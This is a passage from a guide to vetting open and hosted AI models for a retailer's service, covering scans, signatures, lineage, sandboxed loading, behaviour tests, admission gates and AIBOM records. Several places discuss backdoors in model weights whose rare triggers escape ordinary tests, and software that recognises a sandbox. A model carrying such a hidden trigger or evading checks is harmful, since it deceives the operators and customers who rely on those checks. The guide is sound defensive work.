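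| Licence breach | Helps | Blind | Blind | Helps | Blind | Blind | Blind |
| Backdoor in the weights | Blind | Blind | Helps | Helps | Blind | Helps | Helps |
| Poor performance | Blind | Blind | Blind | Helps | Blind | Detects | Helps |

Some of these marks are debatable:

- **Hijacked package, inventory and lookup.** A lookup finds nothing until an advisory exists. Pinning protects better, but a user who first installs the package during the attack will pin the malicious release.
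- **Malicious model file, file scan.** "Detects" assumes a scanner that can read the format and a review of every file in the folder. Scanners' error rates vary widely.
- **Swapped file, hash and signature.** The retailer's own hash reveals only swaps made after the first download. Detecting earlier ones takes the publisher's signature.
- **Licence breach, card and lineage.** A weight comparison can reveal a base model with stricter terms, but a person still has to decide whether the retailer's use breaks them.
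- **Backdoor, behaviour tests.** A sceptic could choose "blind", because ordinary test questions will almost never contain a rare trigger. "Helps" seems fairer, since targeted searches have found some triggers.

None of the checks is rated "detects" for a hijacked package, a licence breach or a backdoor. Because a component with a hijacked package or a backdoor could therefore be accepted, the retailer also has to restrict each accepted component's network connections, file access and permissions to limit the damage it can do.

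### The order of work

Quick checks should come before slow ones, and each check should make the next one safe or meaningful. Scanning a model file takes seconds, while grading 3,000 test answers at a minute each takes 50 hours.

1. **List the components and pin them.** Every later result applies only to particular files, so the reviewer has to fix which files those are.
2. **Scan every file before anything loads it.** This makes it reasonable to open the model on an isolated machine.
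3. **Verify signatures, read the card and compare the lineage.** These checks don't run the model, and they often give a reason to reject it before anyone spends days on tests.
4. **Load the model in a sandbox.** This makes it reasonable to connect the model to a test version of the service.
5. **Test the answers.** The tester must use the exact files, template, adapter and settings that customers will get. Any conversion or quantisation therefore has to come earlier.
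6. **Monitor the service.** Only real use supplies the inputs that nobody thought to test.

The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for its staff, places checking the model card and the publisher's history before downloading the model. That order suits someone choosing among several models, since reading a card takes minutes and can't run any code. For safety, the only requirement on the order is to scan the model before loading it.

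A sandbox run that shows nothing suspicious should never be enough to accept a component. *ZitPit* (2026), a design for controlling the software that AI agents install, treats its sandbox as a source of evidence and warns that malware can wait or recognise that it is in a sandbox. The paper claims only that unknown software can't run on a protected machine before a policy check.

### Which failures stop acceptance

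In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that can allow, quarantine or block a component. Their position paper has no test results, but quarantine is useful because many findings don't clearly justify either allowing or blocking a component. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and records what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by converting the file to a safer format. If loading the model in a sandbox then shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks it.

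The retailer should block a component if:

- its hash or signature doesn't match the expected one;
- an advisory lists that exact version as malicious;
- it starts programs or contacts outside addresses, and nobody can explain why;
- its files plainly contradict its card, as when an eight-billion-weight model takes up 10 kilobytes;
- its licence forbids the intended use;
- it fails a test that the retailer declared essential beforehand.

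Other findings need a person's judgement. They include a file that the scanner couldn't read, a warning about a function with legitimate uses, a missing signature, undisclosed training data, a library flaw that the program may never reach, and a weak score on one type of question. Each quarantined component needs a named reviewer and a deadline, or it will stay in quarantine until somebody under pressure approves it.

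Oxford's checklist is stricter about training data. The reviewer must stop unless they can trace where the model came from and what it was trained on. Taken literally, this would exclude most models on Hugging Face, whose cards usually name no dataset. The retailer could require a known publisher and decide case by case whether to accept undisclosed training data.

How strict the checks should be depends on what the component can do. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (Brandes, 2026) scores a component's authority from 0 to 3 and requires at least the same score for how firmly the organisation has identified the component, how well it controls the route by which the component arrives, and how quickly it can withdraw the component. A model in an isolated demonstration scores about 1 for authority, while the retailer's live chat model scores 3 and needs the strongest controls. The other three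 scores measure control over the file, so a model that is pinned, signed and quick to remove could score 3 on each and still have a backdoor. Brandes leaves the model's behaviour to a separate review.

### The retailer's decision

Suppose `support-8b-4bit` passes the file scan and its weights match Llama 3.1 8B, but it has no signature and its `apache-2.0` tag contradicts Meta's terms. Oxford's checklist also advises against re-uploaded copies that nobody has separately validated. The retailer rejects the copy, gets the support firm's original, quantises it in-house and puts the new file through the whole sequence of checks.

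| Step | Result | Evidence the retailer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and pinning | Exact package versions, and the commit of the firm's original | Lockfile, SBOM, AIBOM, hashes and the date of the vulnerability lookup |
| File scan | No executable code; template matches the laboratory's | Scanner versions, list of files read and template comparison |
| Signature, card and lineage | Firm's signature is valid; weights match Llama; Meta's terms apply | Verification output, saved card, test result and licence decision |
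| In-house quantisation | New file, scanned again and signed by the retailer | Program version, settings, calibration file and both hashes |
| Sandboxed load | Only the expected processes and no connection attempts | Process, file and network logs |
| Behaviour tests | Two minor errors in 3,000 answers, which the service's owner accepts | Questions, answers, grades and settings |
| Approval and monitoring | Live with read access to the current customer's order only | Owner's name, approved hash, review date, rollback plan and service logs |

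The logs should be stored where the model can't change them. *You Built and Signed Your SBOM. Now What?* (Bisi, 2026) recommends keeping one copy of an SBOM with the component, so that a server can check it at deployment, and another in an inventory that people can search later.

### A cluster that refused a signed model

Approving a model does little if a server will load unapproved models anyway. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built a working gate on a Kubernetes cluster with no outside connection. The system packages each model as a container image, so the cluster can check the model before a program opens it. This avoids the case where a container passes its own check and then downloads an unchecked model.

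The policy has four rules:

- The model must come from the internal registry, and the request must identify it by hash.
- The operator must have signed it.
- It must have an AIBOM that the operator also signed.
- The AIBOM must declare an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

The cluster rejected one correctly signed model because its AIBOM declared version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the site had left off its list of accepted licences. Under the first two rules alone, the cluster would have accepted the model. The rejection doesn't mean that running the model would have been illegal, since the GPL lets anyone run covered software.

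Mikhalev tests the gate daily and after every change. Each run tries to start seven pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. One should start, and the other six have planted faults, such as a missing AIBOM or a signature from an unknown key. The test passes only if the cluster refuses each faulty pod under the rule that pod breaks, so a refusal caused by an unrelated error doesn't count.

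The licence rule doesn't verify declarations, so it would accept `support-8b-4bit` if the retailer signed an AIBOM with the uploader's `apache-2.0` tag. If the AIBOM listed the correct licence, the cluster would refuse the model until somebody read Meta's terms and added the licence to the list. The rule also passes if any one model in the AIBOM has a permitted licence, so an organisation that lists several models in one AIBOM should check every entry.

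A gate also has to refuse components when its own software fails. Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* recommends two settings, one that rejects any request that violates policy and one that rejects every request if the policy engine doesn't respond. ControlPlane's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026), which covers the engine Mikhalev used, lists as its first threat a gate set to let requests through when the engine fails, and as its second a missing or badly configured verification policy.

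The server needn't repeat the whole review. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) observes that few people check how a container image was built, because they would need to know the builder, signing identity and source repository for every project they use. Kubernetes therefore offers one signed summary of those checks. The retailer's reviewer could likewise sign a single approval for each file hash, though anyone who stole the reviewer's key could approve any file.

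### Evidence instead of forms: the AIRS framework

Mikhalev's gate checks the declarations in an AIBOM, while the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, which Nathanson and colleagues published in November 2025, records the results of checks. Nathanson's team had first designed a detailed AIBOM form and tried it on their laboratory's internal AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Filling in the form by hand took too much work, many entries rested on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and a complete form didn't mean that anyone understood the model's security.

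An ordinary AIBOM might state that a model uses Safetensors. AIRS adds the loader's policy, a scan for forbidden formats and a record of what the loader accepted or refused. A later reviewer can inspect these results or repeat the check.

Eight of the framework's 41 fields are mandatory: the model's name, repository, version, licence and file hashes, and the three items about safe loading. The base model, signatures and backdoor tests are only recommended. A model could therefore meet every mandatory requirement with no evidence about its lineage or behaviour. Nathanson and colleagues say these levels are not enough to base a decision on, and they reject a single risk score because different uses carry different risks.

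They also compare AIRS with existing formats and find little overlap with CycloneDX. The comparison understates what CycloneDX can hold. For example, they list no counterpart for the base model, which a file's author can record under `pedigree`. But their main point stands, because that field holds only the file author's statement.

AIRS covers a model and its adapters but not the service around them, so the retailer would still need its package inventory, permissions and monitoring.

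### What should trigger a new check

An approval covers one combination of files and settings. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, advises organisations to keep a registry of approved model versions and to test each new version before use. Smaller changes need only some of the steps.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model revision | Every step |
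| Chat template | Template comparison and behaviour tests |
| Adapter | File scan, licence review, sandboxed load, and behaviour tests of the model and adapter together |
| Library or serving engine | Vulnerability lookup, sandboxed load and a short set of behaviour tests |
| Hosted API version | Saved test questions, and a review of the provider's documentation and terms |
| No known change | Daily vulnerability lookup and a full review on the recorded date |

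A short set of behaviour tests might contain 200 questions that a program can grade. Without such a set, a team would face 50 hours of grading after each library update, and would probably delay security fixes or skip the tests.

Somebody also has to notice the change. Google Cloud describes k8s-aibom, a program that monitors a Kubernetes cluster and writes an AIBOM of the AI software it finds. SecurityBrief UK reports that the same cluster state should always produce the same document, so comparing documents from two days should show what changed. The program looks at container images, environment variables and command-line arguments, so it could miss a model file replaced under the same name. The server should therefore still check the file's hash each time it loads the model.

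### Hosted models

The retailer uses a hosted model to answer its hardest questions, so it can't scan that model's files, check a hash, compare weights or load the model in a sandbox. It also doesn't need to worry about those files running code on its own servers. The software that connects to the provider still needs every package check, as the hijacked LiteLLM releases showed.

The contract has to make up for some of the missing evidence. The Australian guidance suggests terms that restrict the use of customer data for training, grant audit rights, set service continuity requirements and divide security responsibilities. The retailer should also ask for notice before the provider changes or withdraws a model version. A small customer may not get audit rights from a large provider, but it can choose a provider that offers fixed versions.

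The US government guidance *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) advises agencies that require SBOMs from cloud platforms to ask for one that covers the live production environment. This SBOM would list what runs for customers, though they would still have to trust the provider to report it accurately.

The model's behaviour is the only evidence the retailer can collect for itself. The retailer can test the model before signing the contract, repeat a saved set of tests at intervals and investigate any sudden change. It should keep the dated contract, documentation, version label and test results together. It should also have a second approved model ready, because it can't keep running an old version once the provider withdraws that version.

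### Whether the gate becomes paperwork

A critic could argue that these records will become an end in themselves, with staff collecting signatures and filling in fields while attackers get in elsewhere. In Vought's memorandum, the US government cancelled its own requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development, because the requirement had "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The failure of Nathanson and colleagues' detailed form also supports this argument.

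A record is worth keeping if it can change a decision. Mikhalev's AIBOM did this when the cluster rejected the model. A dated package list does it when a hijacked release is disclosed and the retailer has to find out within minutes which servers installed it. Even Vought's memorandum still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. Bisi, who thinks SBOMs fail because people abandon them after signing, recommends automatically rescanning stored SBOMs and using them when an incident occurs.

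The critic is right about fields that no rule, search or reviewer uses, and the retailer should delete them. Automation can handle much of the rest, and CISA says organisations now use too much software to assess by hand.

The retailer can also measure whether its gate works. Tan and colleagues propose counting how often staff grant exceptions, how many harmless components the gate stops, and how many quarantine records include an explanation of what to fix. The security team can test the gate directly with planted faults like Mikhalev's, for example by submitting an unsigned model. If the gate accepts the model, the retailer knows it has been keeping records without enforcing them.
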